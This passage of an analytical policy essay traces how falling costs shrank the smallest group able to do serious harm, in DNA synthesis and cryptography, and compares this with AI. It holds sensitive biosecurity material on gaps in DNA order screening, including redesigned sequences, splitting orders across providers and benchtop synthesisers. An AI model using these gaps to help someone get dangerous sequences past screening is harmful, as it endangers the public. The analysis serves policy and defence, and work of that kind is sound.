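| 2002 | Poliovirus | 3 | 3 years | $300,000 (press reports) | 7,500 |
| 2003 | Harmless phage | 4 | 2 weeks, for assembly only | Not stated | 5,400 |
| 2005 | 1918 influenza | 11 | 9 years to recover the sequence | Not stated | 13,500 |
| 2018 | Horsepox | 3 | 6 months | $100,000 (press reports) | 212,000 |

The poliovirus project cost about $40 per letter of the genome and the horsepox project about 47 cents, 85 times less. Over 15 years, that is a fall of about 1.35-fold a year. The two totals may not cover the same expenses, but market prices fell at a fairly similar rate. Rob Carlson, who has tracked the industry for two decades, estimates that gene-length DNA cost roughly $10 a letter in 2000 and 10 cents in the late 2010s, a fall of about 1.3-fold a year. The cost of training GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year, so it dropped as far in five years as the price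 of DNA did in seventeen.

Three scientists made poliovirus, and a team of the same size later made horsepox. Evans, a member of the horsepox team, had studied poxviruses for decades. The price of synthetic DNA had fallen so much that a team of experts could attempt a genome nearly 30 times as long. Neither project shows what a team without experts could do.

### Money and scientists without a weapon

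The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than any of these teams, and its trained scientists included a biologist who had done graduate work in virology. From 1990 it tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax. It released what it had made several times, without any known deaths. Genetic tests later showed that its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 the cult killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon.

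Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had doubts about the MegaSyn work, explains such failures in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Laboratory workers learn much of what they know through practice and from colleagues, and can't fully write down this tacit knowledge. She found that the Soviet programme had trouble moving a process between sites even with complete documents, and had to send experienced staff too. She also blames the way secret programmes are organised. They divide their people into small groups that can't discuss their mistakes, and their leaders often promote people for loyalty rather than competence.

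Kathleen Vogel reached a similar conclusion about the poliovirus synthesis, which others had cited as proof that biology was becoming easy. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), she used interviews with the scientists to show that one part of their work depended on a skill that even trained people in the same laboratory found hard to reproduce from written instructions.

Organisation can't fully explain Aum's failure with biological weapons, because the same secretive cult made sarin. A 2011 CNAS study by Richard Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's chemists had more relevant skill than its biologists. The difference between the two efforts fits the tacit-knowledge argument better than it fits a general claim that terrorists are incompetent.

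The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had sent them alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, and the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the smallest group able to carry out a deadly biological attack was already one person in 2001, but that person relied on decades of experience, a government laboratory, and training and material that others had provided.

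Automation and commercial services are lowering some of these barriers. A scientist can now buy work that once required a skilled colleague, and can use AI models to work out why an experiment failed. In Active Site's well-equipped laboratory, a few beginners completed the core tasks without AI, but most failed. A lack of tacit knowledge seems to slow amateurs down a great deal without stopping all of them.

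### Which barriers carry over to AI

Training a large model also takes tacit knowledge. When Meta's OPT training run kept failing, engineers had to decide when to restart it and what to change, which is the sort of judgement they learn on the job. Meta then published the team's logbook, so later teams could read about problems they would otherwise have had to discover themselves. AI engineers can write down more of what they know than biologists can, because most of their work is already code.

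A finished model removes this barrier for everyone who copies it. Copies of a weights file are identical and give the same quality of answer on suitable hardware, whoever runs them. A biologist who follows another laboratory's written procedure may not get the same results.

A pathogen sample is the nearest biological equivalent to a weights file, because microbes copy themselves and someone who obtains a sample doesn't have to design or build anything. But a living stock needs proper storage and handling, it can change as it grows, and the person who has it may not know exactly what it is, as apparently happened with Aum. A downloaded model has none of these problems, and its user can check in a few seconds that the file is intact.

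Bad organisation is still a barrier for a secretive group that wants to train a model from scratch. It matters less to a group that downloads a model, and AI agents could lower the barrier further by replacing recruits who might quarrel, leave or inform the police. But agents would not necessarily make a badly led project succeed, because somebody still has to choose a sensible goal and notice when the work is going wrong.

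A copied model can be all a group needs for hacking, where the tools and targets are also software, but in biology the group still has to do the laboratory work.

### From rules on research to rules on materials

Scientists made the first rules for genetic engineering themselves. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976. Epstein and colleagues note that the guidelines call for a biosafety committee at each research institution and that the NIH changed their title in 2013 to include synthetic DNA.

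The 1975 Asilomar conference is often held up as a model for AI, and no accident in the experiments its rules covered is known to have caused a disaster. It is uncertain how much credit the rules deserve, because many of the dangers turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared. The rules were also easier to enforce because a few laboratories did most of the work, and most of them wanted money from the same government agencies, which could make compliance a condition of funding. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda.

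The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into force a month after the meeting. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it.

Attempts to control biological knowledge have mostly failed. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity first recommended that journals leave out important details, then reversed its recommendation after the teams revised their papers. The Dutch government required one team to apply for an export licence before publishing, and granted it. Both papers appeared in 2012. The horsepox paper found a publisher after two other journals had rejected it. To suppress a result, a government has to persuade every journal and every scientist who might repeat it before the first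 copy gets out.

Governments have had more success with physical samples. In 1995 an American with links to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by post, and Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters, it extended the rules to possession. Anyone who wants to hold a listed pathogen or toxin, known as a select agent, now needs government authorisation. This makes it much harder for an outsider to buy a sample, but it does less to stop insiders, because a person in Ivins's position would have been authorised.

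Synthesis weakened controls on samples, because a scientist who can build a virus does not need to obtain a sample of it. The law has partly adapted. The genomes of some select agent viruses are themselves select agents. In 2004 Congress also made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years, when this was still very difficult to do. Epstein and colleagues write that the law alarmed DNA companies. It covered any virus with more than 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Two years later, the advisory board recommended repealing the law.

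Export controls extend the same approach across borders. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments founded in 1985, agrees on lists of pathogens and equipment that its members will not export without a licence. American rules also cover synthetic genomes and some DNA fragments. These controls work best against states and companies that need large equipment from abroad. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, criticise the controls for relying on lists of known dangers when the risk increasingly lies in the synthesis process. The UK government's July 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, says that Britain has presented papers on AI risks to the Australia Group and may support new controls on toxins, equipment and technologies.

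### How screening works

A genetic sequence is information that anyone can copy, but it can't do any harm until someone turns it into a molecule. Most laboratories pay a specialist company to do this, which makes synthesis a chokepoint. Mehta and Hopkins consider it the most important one, and it works the same way whether the sequence came from a journal, a human designer or an AI model.

To screen an order, a company runs software that compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If the software finds a match, an expert decides whether it matters, since harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. The company also checks that the customer is a real institution with a plausible reason for the order. It can then fill the order, ask for more information, refuse, or report the customer to the police.

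The industry started doing this voluntarily. In June 2004 George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, proposed that companies screen every order, that governments license synthesis machines, and that a central clearing house look for related orders placed with different firms. Two years later a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000 letters, and had it delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, but the story embarrassed the companies, and seven of them formed a consortium that summer.

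Having experts examine doubtful matches is expensive. Falling DNA prices made synthesis more widely available, but Epstein and colleagues point out that they also left companies less revenue from each order to pay for these checks. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper automated system that would compare orders with a fixed list, with no human analysis. Critics said it would be less effective than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew it within months. Later that year five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which still sets the industry's main screening protocol. The American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

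### The gaps in screening

The most obvious gap is firms that don't screen their orders. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 most large providers screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, aims for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

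Even these targets would leave a determined buyer with a chance. Suppose that 80% of firms screen, that 90% of those recognise a dangerous order, and that firms act independently. One firm chosen at random would then stop the order 72% of the time. The chance that at least one of five firms would fill it is

1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 0.81

But on average 3.6 of the five firms would also have noticed the order. Screening therefore protects much better if firms report the orders they refuse and someone compares the reports, as Church proposed. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a legal safe harbour that would let companies share this information. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep buyers uncertain about which providers might let an order through.

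Screening did badly in at least one realistic test. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, MIT researchers sent 38 providers orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus that good screening should have caught, and 36 providers filled them. The detection rate was far below 90%, though a single test by skilled people doesn't show how often real attackers would succeed.

AI-designed sequences are a newer difficulty. A protein can keep its function when its sequence changes, so software that looks for close matches may miss a redesigned version. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere showed this in 2025, working only on computers. They told the software's makers before publishing, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

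Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, could let customers bypass the companies. They are much like open weights in AI, since they replace a supplier that can refuse a request with a product that the user controls. The comparison isn't exact, because the manufacturer can build a check into a benchtop machine and its owner needs a continuing supply of chemicals, while a user can strip the safeguards out of a downloaded model.

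### The law in late 2026

No country yet requires all DNA companies to screen their orders. The US came closest in 2024, when the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screened. President Trump ordered a replacement for that policy in May 2025. It came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers itself instead of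 relying on their assurances. New benchtop machines must block any job that verified software has not approved, except for limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy does not cover people who take no federal money. By one estimate in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of world purchases at 30% to 40%. If federally funded customers buy as much on average as other American customers, the policy directly covers 22% to 30% of the world market. Its indirect effect may be larger, because a foreign company that wants those customers has to screen their orders and may find it simplest to screen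 every order. But a lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

Biosecurity experts gave the policy a qualified welcome, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT considers some of the wording vague but hopes companies will now screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, although the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back. She also noted that scientists can alter existing organisms without ordering a genome, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

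Two bills in Congress could close the largest gap. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* explains that the Senate bill, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by every gene synthesis provider that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. Major American synthesis companies support a law for the whole market, partly because firms that pay for screening now compete with rivals that don't. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter published by GEN.

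| Place | Measure | Who must screen or buy from firms that do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | In full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | All providers selling to American customers | Before Congress |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Government considering a law |
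| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |

The British guidance applies to every user and provider in the country but has no legal force. In July 2026 the government gave itself a year to decide whether to make it binding, and by August ministers were considering legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European proposal is stricter, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. China has no national rules on screening, though its largest providers have joined the industry consortium and say they follow its protocol.

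### How long the change took

Governance of biology has shifted from controlling knowledge to controlling physical inputs, because inputs are easier to withhold. The same approach suits AI-assisted biology, since a model can supply a design but not the DNA. Computer chips are the obvious physical input to control for AI itself. Restricting chips can delay a group that wants to train a large model, but a group that only wants to run one needs far fewer of them.

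Governments were also slow. In December 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended common screening standards, customer checks, record-keeping and a link to federal funding. An American policy with all of these and independent verification will take full effect nearly 21 years later. The delay has not yet led to a known attack with a synthesised pathogen, probably because DNA became cheaper fairly slowly and laboratory skill stayed scarce. Governments are unlikely to have as much time with AI. If the cost of a $100 million training run fell as fast as the cost of training GPT-2 has, it would be about $1 after 20 years. No trend is likely to hold for that long, but at that rate the cost would fall more than sixfold in two years.

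## Comparison with cryptography

In cryptography, the minimum group can mean either the smallest group that can make encryption strong enough to keep a government out or the smallest group that can break someone else's encryption. The American government tried to control who could make strong encryption and mostly failed. Cipher designers coped much better with the falling cost of breaking codes, because they could make an attacker's work enormously harder with almost no extra work of their own.

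### One programmer and an export law

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, released a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Until then, mostly giant companies and government agencies had used this type of encryption, according to Hidden Heroes' *The Crypto Wars*. Zimmermann had a freelance job and two children, and for years he lacked the time to finish the program. Reason's *Snoopy Joe Biden Accidentally Inspired PGP Encryption* reports that he then worked on it day and night for months, after then-Senator Joe Biden added wording to a bill that might have made surveillance easier. PGP had no funding, no paid staff and no company behind it, according to his website, *Philip Zimmermann*.

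One person could write the program because the mathematics had been public since 1977 and the program ran on a home computer. Writing it took skill and time but hardly any money.

American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. PGP soon spread around the world, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. He said he had not put the program on the internet himself. The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

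The rules covered electronic files but not printed books. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and turned it back into a working program. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, also published a codebreaking machine's design on paper in 1998. A research group at the University of Leuven in Belgium then scanned in the code, according to COSIC's *EFF DES Cracker Source Code*.

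The courts were also turning against the rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had designed, and officials told him he would need an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, an appeals court ruled in May 1999 that source code is speech and that the government could not require him to get permission before publishing his. The court later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. From January 2000, American companies could export much stronger encryption, and anyone could post source code publicly after notifying the government.

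### What the export rules cost

The rules did work on large companies, which had too much to lose by breaking them. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a version with strong encryption to Americans and one with weak encryption to everyone else. *Factorization of a 512-bit RSA Modulus* (Cavallar, Lioen and colleagues, 2000) reports that 95% of online commerce outside the United States still relied on 512-bit keys when the rules changed. The weak encryption probably made foreign traffic easier for American intelligence to read for some years.

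But a criminal or a foreign government could download PGP or buy encryption from someone else. By late 1997, 281 foreign products contained DES, the American government's standard cipher. The people left with weak encryption were mostly ordinary customers who used whatever came with their browser.

The limits assumed that the American government could break encryption that others could not. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) describes 512-bit keys as a compromise that officials thought strong enough for everyday use but that the government could still break. As breaking these keys became cheaper, others could do it too. But many websites and browsers kept supporting the old "export-grade" ciphers for compatibility.

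In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited these leftovers. An attacker between a browser and a website changes the browser's opening message so that it requests an export-grade key. The website sends one, and a faulty browser accepts it. The attacker then breaks the key in several hours and can use it until the website generates a new one, typically when the server restarts. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable.

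That spring *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described a similar attack on another way of agreeing keys. It affected 8.4% of the million most popular websites, 15 years after the American export limits had ended. Most of the vulnerable sites used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of computing on that number, the researchers needed only about 90 seconds to break each connection that used it.

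PGP is a close precedent for published model weights, which anyone can also copy, though it is less clear that a court would treat a file of numbers nobody can read as speech. It is a poor precedent for training a model from scratch, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, which governments can restrict. Zimmermann needed no scarce equipment to write PGP, so the government could only try to control its publication.

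### The cost of breaking a cipher

An encryption key is a string of bits (ones and zeros). If a cipher has no weakness, an attacker has to try keys one by one and will on average find the right one after trying half of them. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work.

*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) shows what this meant for attackers of different sizes. It includes an early table of the smallest groups able to break a key. The times below are averages, and the last three rows assume custom-made chips.

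| Attacker | Budget | Time to break a 40-bit key | Time to break a 56-bit key | Bits needed for protection in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | Spare computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Hacker | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 |
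| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

The 40-bit column was the relevant one abroad, because 40 bits was the general limit for exported mass-market software. Two French graduate students had recently broken a 40-bit key in a few days, using idle computers at their school. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits and takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as long to break, so five hours for a 40-bit key becomes about 38 years.

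The Data Encryption Standard (DES), adopted in 1977, had 56-bit keys. IBM designed it, and the National Security Agency made changes. In the 1990s, American officials still said that breaking one DES message would take months on networks of computers worth millions of dollars. To prove them wrong, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) built a machine in less than a year for under $250,000. In July 1998, the machine found a DES key in 56 hours. The previous record, 39 days, had taken tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet.

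At 88 billion keys a second, EFF had searched only about a quarter of the possible keys, so it was lucky. An average search would have taken

2⁵⁵ ÷ 88 billion ≈ 409,000 seconds, or 4.7 days

That is about 30 times slower than the table's figure for the same money. One likely reason is that Blaze and colleagues spread the cost of designing a chip over a large production run, while EFF had to pay the full design cost for a single machine. Even so, a small non-profit had done what the government said would cost millions of dollars.

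EFF's director, Barry Steinhardt, predicted that within five years a teenager might build a DES cracker for a science fair. His prediction was too optimistic, but in 2006 researchers at two German universities built one for under $10,000 that took about nine days on average to find a key. Adjusted for speed, the hardware cost of breaking a DES key fell about 13-fold in eight years, or 1.4-fold a year. The cost of training GPT-2 fell much faster, about 2.5-fold a year. By 2012 members of the public could recover a DES key in about a day through an online service, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Crack*.

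### From 300 computers to $75

RSA encryption lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. Its public key contains a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who can factor that number into those primes can read the messages.

In the 1970s people thought it virtually impossible to factor a 512-bit number, according to ERCIM, a European research consortium. By 1994, any organisation with a few million dollars could do it, according to one estimate. In August 1999 Cavallar and 16 colleagues factored one after seven months of work, using about 300 computers in six countries and a supercomputer. This took about half the computing they would have expected from their previous record, because two of them had found a better way to set up the problem.

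Ten years later, one hobbyist factored a 512-bit number on a home computer in two and a half months. In 2012 the mathematician Zachary Harris did it in about 72 hours for $75 on computers rented from Amazon, according to his account quoted in *How to make a security geek feel very old* (2012). Harris thought that he couldn't factor 768-bit keys but that a large group or a government such as Iran's could. By 2015, free software let a non-expert factor a 512-bit key in under four hours for the same $75.

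| Year | Group | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Any large organisation | Months | A few million dollars (estimate) |
| 1999 | 17 authors, about 300 computers | 7 months | Not stated |
| 2009 | 1 hobbyist, one computer | 2.5 months | Not stated |
| 2012 | 1 mathematician, rented computers | 72 hours | $75 |
| 2015 | 1 non-expert, rented computers | Under 4 hours | $75 |

If the 1994 estimate meant $3 million, the cost fell 40,000-fold in 18 years, or about 1.8-fold a year. The number of people fell from 17 to one, and the work took less expertise. As with nanochat, specialists had put what they knew into a program that others could run.

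Cryptographers predicted much of this. In 2000, Cavallar and colleagues expected 768-bit keys to become unsafe within ten years, and a research team had factored one by December 2009. Cavallar and colleagues also quoted a formula that gave 2018 as the date for factoring a 1,024-bit key. That was too early, since the public record in 2020 was 829 bits. These forecasts were still far better than any available for AI, where estimates of yearly progress in training methods range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

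### Buying decades in advance

Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for 1996. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, so an attacker gains one bit every year and a half. Over 20 years that is

20 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 13.3 bits

which they rounded up to 14. Adding this to 75 gives 89, and they recommended 90. Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key, so they saw no reason to choose a weak one. If the designers of DES had used 75 bits, an intelligence agency with $300 million would have needed about 70 days for each key in 1996, not 12 seconds.

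The attacker's budget hardly matters against this kind of growth. RAND's classes of attacker range from an amateur with $1,000 to a state with $1 billion, a millionfold difference. Adding 20 bits to a cipher's key makes it about a million times harder to break, which leaves the state no better off than the amateur was before the change.

Longer keys could have kept up even with AI's rate of progress. Suppose breaking ciphers became 14 times cheaper every year, which is Ho's best guess for the combined effect of training methods and falling hardware prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could then break keys log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits longer each year, or 76 bits longer after 20 years. A designer who started with 75-bit keys would need 151-bit keys to maintain the same protection. AES, the cipher that replaced DES in 2001, offers keys of up to 256 bits.

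RSA keys have to be longer because factoring has shortcuts. The work for the best public method grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

where *N* is the number to factor. By this formula, going from 512 to 1,024 bits makes the attack about 7.5 million times harder. It makes decryption roughly eight times slower for the key's owner, which is still a very good bargain.

Not everyone used the cheap defence that was available. Blaze and colleagues note that critics thought DES too weak when it was proposed, more than 20 years before EFF's machine. The message that EFF's machine decrypted in 1998 read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys".

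### When a longer key is not enough

All these margins depend on nobody finding a better attack. Blaze and colleagues warned that there is no definitive way to tell whether a cipher has a shortcut, and that cryptographers consider it rash to assume it doesn't.

Quantum computers are the best-known threat of this kind. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough one could factor numbers efficiently. Doubling the length of an RSA key makes Shor's attack only about eight times harder and slows the owner by roughly the same factor, so longer keys would no longer give the owner an advantage. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take eight hours on a machine with 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Gidney's 2025 estimate was less than a week with under a million qubits. Better methods alone had cut the estimated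 number of qubits more than 20-fold in six years, although no quantum computer at the time was nearly large enough.

The remedy is to replace RSA and similar systems with post-quantum cryptography, which is based on different mathematics. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024. Under rules the NSA (2026) announced in October, new commercial equipment for America's most sensitive government networks must support quantum-resistant methods from 2027, and older equipment that can't must be removed by 2030. Ciphers such as AES need less attention, because a quantum search at most halves a key's effective length, so a 256-bit key would still have an effective length of at least 128 bits.

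### Weaknesses found by AI in 2026

AI models have begun to find shortcuts too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find two improved attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. The model finished the HAWK research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other sped up an attack on a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Neither affected any system in use.

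Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK result is very easy to check. The attack takes a few hours on a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result needs more human attention because even a computer-checked proof is useful only if an expert confirms that it proves the right statement. A small group with a capable model but no cryptographer could therefore recognise some successful attacks but not others.

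Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing new ones. The example of HAWK supports this view, since researchers found the weakness in HAWK before anyone depended on it.

The next discovery did affect systems in use. On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, because AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some current cryptography. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies supported the advice. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding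 their methods. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that there is no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

British officials have confirmed the discovery. After being briefed on it, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another widely used system. Tsai (2026) collects both reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

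The smallest groups known to have found these weaknesses so far are two of the richest AI companies. They did so independently, which suggests that others with similar models could too. The best open-weight models trail the best released models by about four to seven months. If the same lag applied here, counting from the announcement, a much smaller group could find the weaknesses between April and July 2027, about when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing their own systems. The lag could well be longer, because the models used to make the discoveries are unreleased and nobody has measured how far behind open models are at this kind of mathematics. On the other hand, other groups now know that there are weaknesses to find. The number of people who could use a published attack depends on how much computing it takes, which the companies have not disclosed.

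Changing a cryptographic algorithm is also harder than lengthening a key. The NSA warns that some devices check their built-in software with algorithms that owners may be unable to update without replacing the hardware. New encryption also can't protect data that adversaries have already copied, and the NSA says they are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

The new mathematics isn't guaranteed to last either. Anthropic has published four papers on lattices, the structures behind some of the post-quantum standards. The papers show that AI is also being applied to the replacements, but they don't show that those standards are broken, as Kelley (2026) points out in *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organisations should now judge their readiness by how easily they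 can switch algorithms.

### Why most AI capabilities have no key length

Lengthening a key works so well because the defender chooses the key length, and the attacker's work grows far faster with that length than the defender's does. It is hard to find a similar defense in the other fields where AI could help attackers.

Hacking is the dangerous capability most like cryptography, since the defender controls the software. But programmers usually remove flaws one at a time, and an attacker needs only one that they missed. A long key doesn't help if the attacker breaks into the computer that holds it. Some defences are easy, such as strong passwords, but people neglect them. The attackers who broke into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 got in partly through weak passwords.

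Defenders have even less control in biology. Nobody can make people twice as hard to infect each year, and a vaccine against one virus may do nothing against another.

A developer also can't choose how much compute others will need to match its model. OpenAI could withhold GPT-2, but it couldn't keep the cost of rebuilding the model at $43,000. A cipher designer can spend almost nothing and multiply an attacker's costs by a million. A developer can try to raise an attacker's costs by leaving dangerous data out of a model's training, but in the experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, undoing that safeguard cost less than half a percent of what it would cost to train the model.

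## How risk depends on the number of capable groups

If developers can't keep the minimum group size high for long, more and more groups will be able to build each dangerous capability. Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the risks of AI, called this a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", after the observation that computing power keeps getting cheaper. He wrote that every eighteen months "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one ...".

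The claim that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months is a joke, but its arithmetic is useful. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If destroying the world took an IQ of 160, about 250,000 of the world's 8 billion people would qualify. Thirty years later, the requirement would be 140, and about 31 million would qualify. Lowering the threshold by an eighth would therefore increase the number of people above it about 120-fold. Lowering the financial cost would probably have a similar effect, since far more groups can raise $100,000 than $100 million.

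The argument that this growth leads to catastrophe depends on four claims:

- Technology keeps shrinking the smallest group able to cause mass destruction.
- A small share of the groups that could cause it would choose to.
- The groups act independently, so their individual risks add up.
- Defences don't improve fast enough to stop them.

### Easy nukes

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

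In his main example, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In Bostrom's scenario, secrecy would have failed because other scientists would have made the same discovery. Governments might have banned glass, but probably only after losing several cities. Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black ball so far through luck, not careful policy.

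Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present one, the police can't reliably stop every small group from preparing a serious crime, and countries can't reliably cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

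Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In his argument, the risk depends on how much harm the minimum group can do as well as on its size. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

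### The formula for many groups

Suppose that *N* groups can each cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year. The chance that one group does nothing is 1 − *p*. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at one in a million, the formula gives these results:

| Capable groups | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years |
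|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% | Over 99.99% |

While the risk is small, it is close to *N* × *p*, so halving either number roughly halves it. But Bostrom thinks halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would reduce the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. It might take one attacker to devastate civilisation, or thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers reduces that number by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 5% to 10% of a range of three to six orders.

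By the same reasoning, on Bostrom's assumptions, a policy has to change the number of capable groups by orders of magnitude to affect the risk much. Falling costs might increase the number by that much, since training a model at GPT-2's level became about 1,100 times cheaper in seven years.

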